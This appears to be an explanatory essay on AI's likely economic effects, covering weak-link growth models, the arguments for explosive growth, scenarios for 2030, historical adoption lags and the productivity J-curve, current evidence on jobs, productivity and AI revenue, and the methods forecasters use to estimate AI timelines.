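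Readers have drawn opposite conclusions from this work. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) treats Jones's essay as a strong reason to expect only modest effects in the medium term. But according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), growth rises to 13% a year by 2040 in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario. That is more than six times the usual rate and within the "decade or two". Bayesian Investor thinks even this is too slow and expects at least 30% by then, mainly because it expects automation to happen sooner. Weak links support the modest view only if they take a long time to automate, and we can't learn from the model how long that will be.

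### The argument for explosive growth

In the weak-link formula, output becomes infinite as the automated share approaches 100%. The formula has to fail before then because it treats automated work as free, while machines need energy, materials and replacement parts. Some economists argue that growth could become explosive if machines supplied those as well. In 2019 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed that some models of full automation lead to a singularity, meaning that growth accelerates without limit. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argued similarly in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), but after reviewing the objections they concluded that high confidence in explosive growth was not justified.

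The argument has four premises:

1. Machines can do every task that people do, at a competitive cost.
2. Machines can build more machines.
3. Machines can do research, so having more of them also leads to better methods.
4. Nothing else runs short, and nobody stops the process.

Some tasks will probably always need a person, either because machines can't do them or because customers want a human. This is the usual objection to full automation, and it is much stronger if those tasks make up a large share of work. If 5% of work stayed human and σ were 0.5, output could rise 400-fold. Cognitive occupations employ about 62% of American workers, and if only their work became free, output would rise about sevenfold and then stop growing. The argument therefore depends more on whether robots can do most physical work than on whether they can do all of it.

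If machines did everything, including building more machines, they would multiply at the rate

g = i × b − δ

where i is the share of output that people reinvest, b is the yearly output per dollar of machines, and δ is the share of machines that wears out each year. The world now invests about a quarter of its output. In a standard calibration, a dollar of yearly output takes $3.50 of capital, so b is 0.29, and 5% of capital wears out each year. Those numbers give growth of only 2.1% a year. Full automation alone is therefore not enough for explosive growth. At the same rates of investment and wear, 30% growth would require b to be 1.4, so that a machine produces its own cost in under nine months.

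The $60,000 humanoid robot in the earlier cost estimate would replace about $52,500 of human work a year if it ran 20 hours a day, so it would take nearly 14 months to pay back. Because each robot would last only three years, a third of them would wear out every year, and 30% growth would require a payback time of less than five months. Cheaper and faster robots could make that growth possible, as could reinvesting much more than a quarter of society's output, but nobody has shown that either will happen.

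Research makes growth accelerate. When machines supply every input, doubling the number of machines doubles output even with unchanged methods, and better methods raise it further. The main objection is that ideas get harder to find. One estimate from the historical record is that doubling research effort eventually raises the stock of ideas by only 27%. If that also raised output per machine by 27%, each doubling of the machine stock would take about a fifth less time than the one before, ignoring wear. If the first doubling took ten years, the next three would take about eight, six and five years. Growth would accelerate, but it would take decades to become explosive unless it started fast.

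This condition is easier to meet than the one for software that improves itself on a fixed stock of chips. That software needs a return on research above 1, but here the machines also make more chips, so any positive return is enough. Research could still be slow for practical reasons. Aghion and Bunel note that AI can propose millions of new materials, but somebody then has to make and test them.

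The last premise is about natural resources and politics. Land and minerals are harder to increase than machines. Suppose such inputs account for 5% of costs, their supply is completely fixed, everything else becomes unlimited and σ is 0.5. Output could then rise 20-fold, which would take about 11 years at 30% growth a year. Fixed resources could therefore end explosive growth without preventing it from starting. Governments could prevent it from starting by restricting what machines may do or how fast companies may build. Erdil and Besiroglu list regulation among the main open questions, and economic models offer no good way to estimate its effect.

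### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, September 2026) presents a model, written for the Anthropic Institute, that lets readers see what different assumptions imply over a much shorter period. The model divides American jobs into cognitive occupations, which include management, professional, sales and office work, and all others. AI affects only the cognitive occupations, where it either helps a worker with a task or does the task alone, in which case the work passes from labour to capital. Displaced workers look for new jobs, mostly in the other group, and some are unemployed for a while. The model treats tasks as weak links, with σ set at 0.5.

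| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Share of all work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work actually done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use in which AI works alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results for 2030** | | | |
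| GDP above the path without AI | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Multiplying the top two rows gives the share of all work done with AI, which is 4%, 12% or 30%, up from 1.4% in mid-2026.

Hulten's rule still explains much of the result. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, the labour share is 0.6, the affected share is 0.5, usage is 0.6 and the gain is 0.8 in logarithms. Multiplying these gives a TFP gain of 14.4%, close to the exact figure of 13.4%. GDP rises by much more than TFP because investors respond to higher returns by adding capital, which leaves the capital stock 56% larger than it would have been without AI.

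That response is one of the less certain parts of the model. GDP in the extreme scenario is only 21% above the path without AI if the response is much weaker, and 43% above it if capital is unlimited at an unchanged return. Korinek and colleagues chose a fairly strong response because investors around the world finance computing capacity and companies can build it in a year or two. This may be too strong for such rapid growth, since new chip factories take several years to build.

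Faster research adds very little by 2030. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger than without AI, because AI can't do the physical parts of research and new ideas take decades to have their full effect. The model also has no feedback loop in which research improves AI itself, so any such progress has to be included in the assumed productivity gains from the start. Without that loop, the model can't produce a singularity, and Korinek and colleagues say their research effects are probably a lower bound.

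They also leave out rapid progress in robotics, which is largely why they stop at 2030. Few general-purpose robots do useful work today, so this omission probably makes little difference over three years, but it would matter much more afterwards. In the extreme scenario, wages outside the cognitive occupations are 34% higher than they would be without AI. A robot that competes with a $30-an-hour worker today would then compete with one who costs about $40, so some robots that lose money now would become worth buying.

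Total labour income in the extreme scenario is almost the same as it would have been without AI, because workers get a smaller share of a much larger economy. In *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, Tabarrok (2026) takes this as evidence that a falling labour share need not make workers poorer overall. However, cognitive workers as a group earn 31% less than they would have without AI, and other workers gain nearly as much as cognitive workers lose.

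Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the three scenarios and say that none can yet be ruled out. The substantial scenario is in the middle only because they chose one set of assumptions on either side of it. The median answers in their survey of 10,980 American adults imply almost the same outcome as that scenario, with GDP 8.6% higher, but the survey measures what the public expects from AI and isn't independent evidence for that outcome.

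People are already quoting the extreme scenario as more than an illustration. In October the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told a meeting of the IMF and World Bank that, according to an internal model, American GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030 if AI spread through the economy in the coming year. Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* rightly notes that this is not a prediction, but it describes the scenario as one in which AI does almost all knowledge work. In the model, AI does a little under half of it.

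The scenarios are most useful when checked against data. On the model's curves, the share of work done with AI reaches about 1.9% by mid-2027 in the modest scenario, 2.8% in the substantial one and 4.5% in the extreme one. Surveys of AI use may be too rough to distinguish the lower two, but they should show whether the economy is anywhere near the extreme path. GDP will be a much worse guide at that point, because nearly all of the difference in output between the scenarios comes after 2027.

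### Why one capability trend supports such different estimates

The simple weak-link model can produce nearly the whole range of published estimates without any change to its structure. The table keeps σ at 0.5 and varies only how much work AI and robots take over, how much cheaper they make it, and how long the change takes. It leaves out extra capital and faster research, both of which would raise the larger figures.

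| Work affected | Fall in its cost | Output multiplied by | Extra growth per year over 10 years | Over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 27% | 1.015 | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| 30% | 40% | 1.15 | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| 62% (all cognitive work) | 90% | 3.0 | 12% | 3.7% |
| 62% | 100% | 6.9 | 21% | 6.7% |
| 95% | 100% | 400 | 82% | 22% |

A time horizon that doubles every few months is compatible with every row of the table, because it doesn't show what share of the economy's work resembles METR's test tasks, how much firms save after paying people to check the results, or whether robots will reach the other 38% of jobs. Even if two people agree completely about what AI can do today, one who expects it to stay close to its present uses will get a figure near the top, and one who expects the trend to extend to nearly all work will get a figure near the bottom.

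They would also expect different changes in prices. If weak links are holding the economy back, the work that AI can't do should take up a growing share of spending, and wages for it should rise faster than other wages. If AI and robots are removing the weak links, that share should stop growing even as output grows faster. Economists could look for this shift in spending and wages well before GDP data can show whether growth has permanently changed.

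## How long adoption takes and what economic data show so far

A company that buys an AI system still has to decide which work to give it, who checks the results and what the staff should do instead. Economists who expect large effects from AI often attribute the lack of change in national statistics to how long this reorganisation takes. There is some evidence for this explanation from earlier technologies.

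### Steam, electric motors and computers

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated that steam added very little to British productivity growth before 1830 and contributed most in the second half of the nineteenth century, after high-pressure engines had spread.

Electricity took about 40 years to overtake steam in manufacturing. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, and American factories began to switch in the 1890s. Electric power did not pass steam until around 1920, and the transition lasted until the 1940s, according to Senate testimony by Rinehart (2026).

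The economic historian Paul David explained this delay by the way factories used power. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried power from it to each machine. Owners packed the machines around the shaft, often on several floors. At first they just replaced the engine with a large electric motor, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The big gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. A factory could then spread over one floor, with the machines arranged in the order of the work. But that usually required a new building, and few owners would tear down a factory that still made money.

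Computers were also slow to raise measured productivity. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American labour productivity growth roughly doubled in the mid-1990s and stayed high for about a decade. Mukherjee notes in *The AI productivity boom has begun* that the gains from information technology came in waves, long after the first investments, and were hard to measure at the time.

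The lag for computers was about 15 years if we count from IBM's personal computer of 1981, but over 40 if we count from the first commercial machines. We can't predict how long AI will take from three cases with such arbitrary starting dates. The reason for the delay is easier to apply to AI than the length of the delay, because an office that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else is like a factory that replaced its steam engine with one big motor.

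### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described how such a delay affects official figures. Their productivity J-curve is a dip in measured productivity while firms invest in using a new technology, followed by a rise. It works as follows:

1. A firm moves some of its staff from their ordinary work to redesigning processes, training colleagues and organising data.
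2. This makes the firm better organised, which is valuable, but the firm doesn't sell that improvement and statisticians mostly don't count it as output. Measured output falls while working hours stay the same, so measured productivity falls.
3. When the staff return to their ordinary work, the firm produces more than before.
4. The figures now exaggerate the improvement, because they treat the extra output as if it came from nowhere, when it is partly the return on an investment that nobody recorded.

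Suppose each firm puts a tenth of its staff on reorganisation for three years and afterwards produces 20% more with the same people. If a tenth of all firms start each year, the whole economy follows this path:

| Year | Firms reorganising | Firms finished | Measured productivity compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% | −1% |
| 3 | 30% | 0% | −3% |
| 4 | 30% | 10% | −1% |
| 5 | 30% | 20% | +1% |
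| 7 | 30% | 40% | +5% |
| 10 | 30% | 70% | +11% |
| 13 | 0% | 100% | +20% |

For the first three years, the figures are the same as they would be if all this effort were wasted. If productivity would otherwise have grown by 2% a year, it grows by about 1% a year for three years and then by about 4%. The dip is also easy to miss, because a year of 1% growth is not unusual.

### Technologies that looked early and stalled

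A slow start does not show that a technology will later boom. Steam, electricity and computers all grew slowly for a long time before they boomed, but historians study them because they boomed, and technologies that stalled also started slowly.

A new technology's small early economic effect is compatible with a large later one but is not evidence for it. In the late 1960s, airlines held options on more than 70 Concorde supersonic airliners. When passenger flights began in 1976, an optimist could have explained their negligible economic effect as the usual lag. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service, and the last one retired in 2003. Nuclear power got much further before it stalled. It supplied about 17% of the world's electricity in the mid-1990s and supplies about 9% today.

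A technology can succeed and still add little to long-run growth. In a paper described by Fortune (2025), Martin Baily and three co-authors give the example of the light bulb, whose boost to productivity growth ended once everyone had one. They contrast it with the dynamo, which prompted one invention after another. They think AI will most likely make a noteworthy contribution to the level of productivity, but they consider a wide range of outcomes plausible.

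Federal Reserve staff are more confident that AI is comparable to the dynamo. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI already has every feature of a general-purpose technology, and they think it is likely to have large and persistent effects on productivity. Concorde is a poor comparison for AI because it neither spread widely nor kept improving. Nuclear power is a better warning, because its use grew quickly for decades before cost and public opposition stopped that growth.

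### Will AI spread faster?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI adoption to take decades too. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, getting people to use them, and adapting organisations and laws. Benchmarks mainly track invention. Progress in invention does little to speed up changes to organisations and laws, which depend on training, contracts and regulation. They expect people to demand long experience with a machine before trusting it where mistakes are dangerous, as happened with self-driving cars.

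They also distrust user counts as a measure of adoption. In an August 2024 survey, 40% of American adults reported using generative AI, which produces text, images or code, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

The usual reply is that AI needs no new buildings or wiring, because people can reach it through devices they already own. Stanford HAI estimates that generative AI reached 53% of the population within three years of its mass-market launch, faster than the personal computer or the internet. However, trying a free chatbot takes much less commitment than buying a computer did in 1985. Estimates also vary by source. The OECD found that 37% of people in its member countries used generative AI in 2025, according to IT-Online's *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* (2026).

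A stronger reply is that AI can do some of the reorganising itself, whereas an electric motor could not redesign a factory. An AI agent can connect two old databases, write instructions for a new process or move a company's code to a new system. Brynjolfsson has found a small group of "power users" who automate whole workflows with agents and finish in hours what used to take weeks. This makes a lag of several decades less likely, at least in work done mostly with software and documents.

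Surveys seem to conflict on how many firms use AI. The OECD found that 20% of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, as did 52% of those with at least 250. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* reports that 69% of businesses used it, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

Differences in definition and sampling probably explain part of the gap, and weighting can matter just as much. Suppose an economy has 99 firms with ten workers each and one firm with 990. If the large firm and 20 of the small ones use AI, 21% of firms use it, but those firms employ 60% of workers. Both figures are correct, and either may appear in a headline.

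Surveys agree much more about how intensively firms use AI. Carollo and colleagues find that most American firms use it lightly or not at all, although they did most of their analysis in June 2026. A survey of American executives in *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found adoption "widespread but shallow". According to The New Republic's *A New Study Suggests That Robots Aren’t Taking Your Job Anytime Soon*, a St. Louis Fed survey of workers found that in 75% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI. Even for the tasks with the most AI use, such as preparing research reports, the adoption rate was only about 60%.

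Firms' reasons for not using AI support Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. In an August 2026 survey by the New York Fed, over a third of the firms that did not use AI worried about privacy or security, a similar share worried about accuracy, and about a third lacked staff with the right skills. They cited cost least often, so cheaper AI would not persuade many of them. More accurate AI might, and AI that takes less skill to set up would also help. Privacy concerns depend more on contracts and law, which better models do little to change.

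### Jobs

The clearest sign of an effect on employment is among young workers. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) follows 25,000 American firms through their payroll records and ranks occupations by how much of their work a language model could speed up. These are the yearly changes in employment since the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022:

| | Least exposed occupations | Most exposed occupations |
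|---|---|---|
| Workers of all ages | +2.0% | +1.1% |
| Workers aged 22 to 25 | +2.0% | −3.8% |

By April 2026 the gap for young workers had grown to about 18%, but they made up only 7.4% of the sample. Even if AI had caused the whole gap and it applied to every young worker, total employment would be only about 1.3% lower. A severe effect on one group can therefore be nearly invisible in national figures.

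Researchers disagree about whether AI caused the decline in junior hiring. One study found that junior employment fell sharply in firms that adopted AI compared with firms that did not. A Danish study found the same pattern by age, but the pattern was unrelated to whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI. Another study attributes the decline to remote work, which is common in the same occupations. The Budget Lab at Yale found little relationship between AI exposure and total employment. The Stanford researchers who reported the original finding revised their paper in August and wrote that they do not regard it, or any single study, as definitive (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026).

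The Danish result is the hardest to reconcile with the AI explanation because it compares firms directly. But employers' encouragement is a rough measure of use, since many people use chatbots without it.

Layoffs because of AI are still rare, reported by only 4% of the service firms in the New York Fed's survey. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) cites early evidence that firms are hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them. According to IBTimes UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs and Weigh Donald Trump's Stimulus Options*, the economist Jason Furman fears that this could change in a recession, when firms might cut staff and never rehire them. If he is right, employment figures could change little for years and then worsen abruptly.

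### Productivity

Some economists think the upward part of the J-curve has begun. In February 2026 Brynjolfsson estimated that American productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the 1.4% average of the past decade (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). Revised data showed that employers had added 181,000 jobs that year, not the 584,000 first reported, while output had kept growing. Brynjolfsson concluded that the country was moving from an investment phase to a "harvest phase", though he wanted several more periods of growth to confirm it.

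AI is unlikely to be the main cause of the recent pickup in productivity growth. Carollo and colleagues find that most of the pickup came before generative AI had spread, and that AI's effect so far appears small. Soto and colleagues find that productivity has grown faster in the industries most exposed to AI, such as finance and information, but that the differences between industries have been fairly consistent over time. If AI were behind the pickup, the exposed industries' lead in productivity growth should have widened.

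Workers and investors see larger gains than the national data show. The St. Louis Fed asked workers how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI and estimated a productivity gain of about 5%. Such estimates can be badly wrong, as METR's first trial with programmers showed. Mukherjee describes a study that inferred AI's effect from the share prices of firms that employ many programmers. By the end of 2025, investors were valuing these firms as if AI had permanently raised their programmers' productivity by 32.6%.

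Even if the investors are right, the effect on the whole economy would be hard to see. A 32.6% rise in productivity cuts the cost of making software by about a quarter. Software is roughly 2% of American GDP, so by Hulten's rule the economy would gain about 0.5%, probably spread over several years.

### What building data centres adds to GDP

Company spending on AI also affects the economy. This is the easiest effect to find in the data, but it is weak evidence that AI is useful, because building a data centre adds the same amount to GDP whether or not anyone later uses it.

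Data-centre spending also adds less to GDP than many people assume. By the third quarter of 2026, American spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. Using the Federal Reserve's model of the economy, Furman estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that this had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. He assumes that companies import about three-quarters of what they buy, including roughly 90% of the computers. GDP counts only what a country produces itself, so it excludes these imports, which are worth about 1% of GDP.

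Rising share prices during the boom made people richer, and they spent more. Furman puts the total effect, including this extra spending, at 0.6% of GDP, with unemployment about 0.3 percentage points lower. His estimate depends on one model and leaves out any productivity gains from AI, which he describes as "debatable and not large".

Imports also explain much of the disagreement over how much AI investment contributed to American economic growth in 2025. Some economists attributed 92% of that year's growth to it, while Goldman Sachs put the contribution at "basically zero", according to The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* (2026). The economists with high figures mostly did not subtract foreign-made equipment. Capital Economics estimates that AI investment added about 0.3 percentage points to growth in 2025, according to CBS News' *Data centers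 are unpopular* (2026).

### AI companies' revenue as an early signal

Revenue is a better sign of usefulness than investment because it comes from customers. It also appears within months, while productivity figures take years to interpret. AI industry revenue reached an annual rate of $345 billion in October 2026, 4.2 times the rate a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026).

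That revenue is only about 0.3% of world output. If customers gained twice as much as they paid, their net gain would be another 0.3%, which is far too little to stand out in growth figures. Fast-growing revenue is therefore consistent with flat productivity for now. Flat productivity would be much harder to explain after two more years of revenue growth at the same rate, when revenue would be about $6 trillion, or 5% of world output.

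Most of the recent growth has come from existing customers spending more. Ramp, a payments company, tracks 85,000 business customers, and 45% of them pay for Anthropic's services. That share has barely grown since July, and OpenAI's has been flat since mid-2025. But businesses that were already paying Anthropic in the third quarter of 2025 spent about ten times as much a year later. Firms may therefore be using AI more even where the share of firms using it has stopped growing, and annual surveys that ask firms whether they use AI will miss this.

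Revenue overstates AI's value if firms are paying for experiments they will later abandon, and understates it if competition keeps prices low. Furman points out in Krugman's *A conversation with Jared Bernstein and Jason Furman* (2026) that customers can easily switch between Claude and ChatGPT, which limits what either company can charge. Many people also use AI for free. Stanford HAI estimates that American consumers got $172 billion a year of value from generative AI beyond what they paid, a kind of benefit that GDP leaves out.

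The economist Jared Bernstein thinks the industry would need $2 trillion to $3 trillion in revenue to justify its planned investment. Revenue would reach that level in 15 to 18 months at October's growth rate, or in two and a half to three years if it only doubled each year. A shortfall could cause a crash, but it wouldn't show that AI is useless, since investors can overpay for a technology that later transforms the economy. Many railway investors lost their money in the 1840s, but the railways remained in use.

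### The Stanford Transformation Tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab combines 12 American indicators in its Transformation Tracker. For each one, the lab asks whether recent values are higher than past behaviour would lead us to expect:

1. It adjusts the indicator, where necessary, so that a rise points towards transformation.
2. It fits a straight trend to data that usually run from 1997 to 2019, allowing for the fact that one unusual year often follows another.
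3. It simulates many paths that the indicator could have taken after 2019 if its trend had stopped at the 2010 level.
4. It compares the latest one-year average with those paths. A value at or above the 95th percentile counts as strong evidence, and one between the 80th and the 95th as mild. A value at or below the 20th percentile counts as contradictory, and anything else is neutral.

These are the ratings of 1 July 2026 behind the lab's verdict of no decisive evidence:

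| Rating | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Neutral (6) | Output growth; total factor productivity growth; labour productivity growth; energy use; capital's share of the cost of electronics; the highest such share in any industry |
| Mild (4) | Real interest rates; electricity generation; computing equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and research |
| Strong (2) | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |

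In May, seven indicators had been neutral and three mild. A change of one is weak evidence of a real shift, because some indicators will cross a threshold by chance. If nothing had changed since 2010, each would have a 20% chance of rating mild or strong, so we would expect two or three of the 12 to get those ratings.

Six did, but the third step makes that result less impressive. The simulated paths stay at the 2010 level, so an indicator that had been rising steadily since 1997 can reach "strong" just by continuing to rise, as both strong indicators did. The lab chose this method deliberately, because a long rise in capital's share of income could be part of a slow transformation.

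Two of the neutral indicators are more specific to explosive growth. They measure the share of spending on a product that goes to the owners of capital rather than to workers, counting the whole supply chain. If machines could build more machines without human help, this share would approach 100%. In electronics it is flat or falling slightly, and the highest share in any industry is below its peak from earlier this century.

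### How much flat data should change a forecast

Bayes' rule shows how far such evidence should move someone's beliefs. Take two hypotheses. In the first, AI is in the early phase of a large economic effect. In the second, its effect will stay small. The odds after seeing the data are

new odds = old odds × (chance of the data under "early phase" / chance of the data under "small effect")

Suppose we start by giving "early phase" and "the effect will stay small" a 50% chance each. If the effect will stay small, we would expect flat productivity data, so we give them a 95% chance under that hypothesis. But a large effect would probably not show up yet either, so we give them an 80% chance under "early phase". Seeing flat data then lowers the odds of "early phase" from 1 to 0.8/0.95, or 0.84, and its probability from 50% to 46%. Someone who started at 10% would end at about 9%, so flat data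 can't settle the disagreement between people with these two starting points.

The numbers below are equally illustrative, and each row starts again from 50%.

| Observation | Chance under "early phase" | Chance under "small effect" | New probability of "early phase" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity flat in 2026 | 80% | 95% | 46% |
| Investment boom in 2026 | 90% | 70% | 56% |
| Productivity still flat in 2031 | 30% | 95% | 24% |
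| AI-exposed industries pull clearly ahead | 30% | 5% | 86% |
| They do not pull ahead | 70% | 95% | 42% |

The longer productivity data stay flat, the more informative they become, but only if supporters of the J-curve say in advance when productivity should rise. Otherwise they can attribute a dip to investment and a rise to the results of that investment, and no outcome would count against their view.

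A good indicator would look very different under the two hypotheses. Soto and colleagues suggest watching for a widening productivity gap between industries with high and low exposure to AI, productivity gains where firms have invested heavily, and a lasting change in employment among exposed workers. Comparing similar firms would be better still, especially if some had adopted AI for reasons unrelated to how well they were already doing. The tracker's measure of capital's share along the supply chain would be useful later, since it should hardly move unless machines were replacing labour at every stage of production.

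Better measures of output would help too, particularly in services. Suppose AI lets a law firm review twice as many contracts with the same staff, and competition halves the price per contract, so the firm's revenue doesn't change. Statisticians often estimate a service firm's output from its revenue, so they would record no productivity gain unless they adjusted for the lower price or counted the contracts.

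## How forecasters combine the evidence

Published estimates of when AI will match people run from the 2030s to the next century. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, reports central estimates in the 2030s from prediction markets and models based on computing power. In the latest large survey of AI researchers, the median year was 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for machines that can do every occupation.

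An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the two answers should be close. The review links the later date to the time economic deployment takes, but both survey questions were about when automation would be feasible, not when firms would adopt it. The wording alone seems to have moved the answer by 69 years. A survey one year earlier gave answers of 2060 and 2164.

Extending a trend or applying Gott's rule covers only one of the steps between a test score and a changed economy. To cover all the steps, forecasters mostly use conditional surveys, scenario sets, timeline models or chains of probabilities.

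### Conditional surveys

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked people how likely three levels of AI capability were and how fast the American economy would grow under each. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average.

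The scenarios describe what AI can do by the end of 2030, at the cost and reliability of people today:

- **Slow:** AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory.

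These are the economists' answers. The probabilities are averages and the growth rates are medians.

| Scenario | Probability | Yearly growth, 2025–2029 | Yearly growth, 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Moderate | 47.4% | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Weighted average | | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Economists' overall forecast | | 2.5% | 2.5% |

To get the weighted average, we multiply each growth rate by the probability of its scenario and add the results. For the earlier period this is

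0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.14 × 3.3 ≈ 2.5

The match with the overall forecast shows that the economists' answers fit together, though Karger and colleagues had asked people to reconsider inconsistent ones.

In this calculation, the forecast depends on both the probability of rapid progress and the growth expected under it. An economist who became certain of rapid progress would raise the growth forecast for 2025–2029 only from 2.5% to 3.3%. One who kept the probability of rapid progress at 14% but expected it to bring 10% growth would raise the forecast slightly more, to 3.4%.

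The low figure for 2025–2029 is not very informative, because the period ends before the scenario's abilities have to exist. The figure for 2045–2049 is more surprising. Machines would by then have outperformed people at most tasks for over 15 years, yet the median economist expects growth of only 3.5%. AI specialists expect 5.3%, superforecasters 4.0% and the public 4.5%. All four forecasts are far below Davidson's 30%.

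The economists' most common reason was that new technologies take decades to spread. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Slow adoption is a good reason to expect little change by 2030 but a weaker reason to expect little by 2050. An ageing population should matter less if robots can do most physical work. Karger and colleagues suggest that people's forecasts may have stayed too close to past growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently.

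### Whether experts disagree about capability or its effects

Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they expect different progress in AI, not because they hold different views about economics. Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They pooled the economists' forecasts of growth to 2030 and divided the variance, a measure of spread, into four parts:

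| Source of the spread | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Disagreement about effects therefore contributes about 50 times as much as disagreement about capability. Both are small compared with the economists' uncertainty about their own forecasts.

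The last row is tiny partly because these economists think the scenario makes little difference to growth. The calculation weights disagreement about the scenario by the square of the gap in growth between rapid progress and the other two scenarios. That gap is about one percentage point. If it were seven points, disagreement about the scenario would contribute 49 times as much, or nearly 15% of the present total, about the same as disagreement about effects.

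The result is therefore good evidence about academic economists but weak evidence about why those economists disagree with people who expect explosive growth. The sample included only 27 people from AI companies, and Karger and colleagues capped growth at 10% when they pooled the forecasts. They accept that even their rapid scenario may fall short of what some people in the industry expect. Cunningham could be right about that wider disagreement.

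### Scenario sets

Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) described four paths for AI progress in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Progress could stall, slow, continue or accelerate, and they judged all four paths plausible. The outcomes range from AI staying at about its early-2026 level to AI broadly surpassing human abilities by 2030. According to The Northlines, the experts involved had little confidence that they could predict anything with certainty.

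A planner can sometimes use a set of plausible paths without knowing how likely each one is. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion on every path and prevents a $20 billion loss only if progress accelerates. It is worth buying if the chance of acceleration is above 5%, and someone who considers acceleration plausible at all may be willing to say the chance is that high. If the safeguard prevented a loss of only $2 billion, the chance would have to exceed 50%, and the planner would need a probability estimate, which the set doesn't provide.

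*AI 2030 Scenarios*, published by Britain's Government Office for Science, describes five scenarios ranging from "Slow Burn" to "Take-Off". Officials are meant to test policies against all five, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026).

Listing four scenarios does not give each a 25% chance, and splitting acceleration into two versions would not make it more likely. A set that calls everything from a stall to superhuman AI plausible is almost impossible to prove wrong, but new evidence can still rule out parts of it. Time horizons kept growing after the OECD paper appeared in February, so AI did not stall at its February level, at least in software, though it could still stall at a higher one.

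### Timeline models

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, publishes a model that forecasts the dates of AI milestones, chiefly the automated coder. That milestone is reached when the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The original version of the model estimated the date by extrapolating METR's time horizons to the length the modellers thought such a system would need.

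That date depends heavily on whether each doubling of the horizon is harder or easier than the one before. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing this parameter, one of 33 in the full model, could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the horizon was one working week in November 2026, the next doubling takes 3.6 months, and an automated coder needs a horizon of 125 working years. That is 12.6 doublings away. If each doubling takes f times as long as the last, n doublings take

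3.6 × (1 − fⁿ) / (1 − f) months

or 3.6n months if f is 1.

| Each doubling compared with the last | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|
| 20% shorter | Spring 2028 |
| 10% shorter | Early 2029 |
| Same length | Late summer 2030 |
| 10% longer | Late 2033 |
| 20% longer | Spring 2040 |

The time-horizon data do not yet show which row is right, so the modellers have to use their judgement, which also changes. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, brought his median forward from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, partly because of new models and a shorter estimate of the current doubling time.

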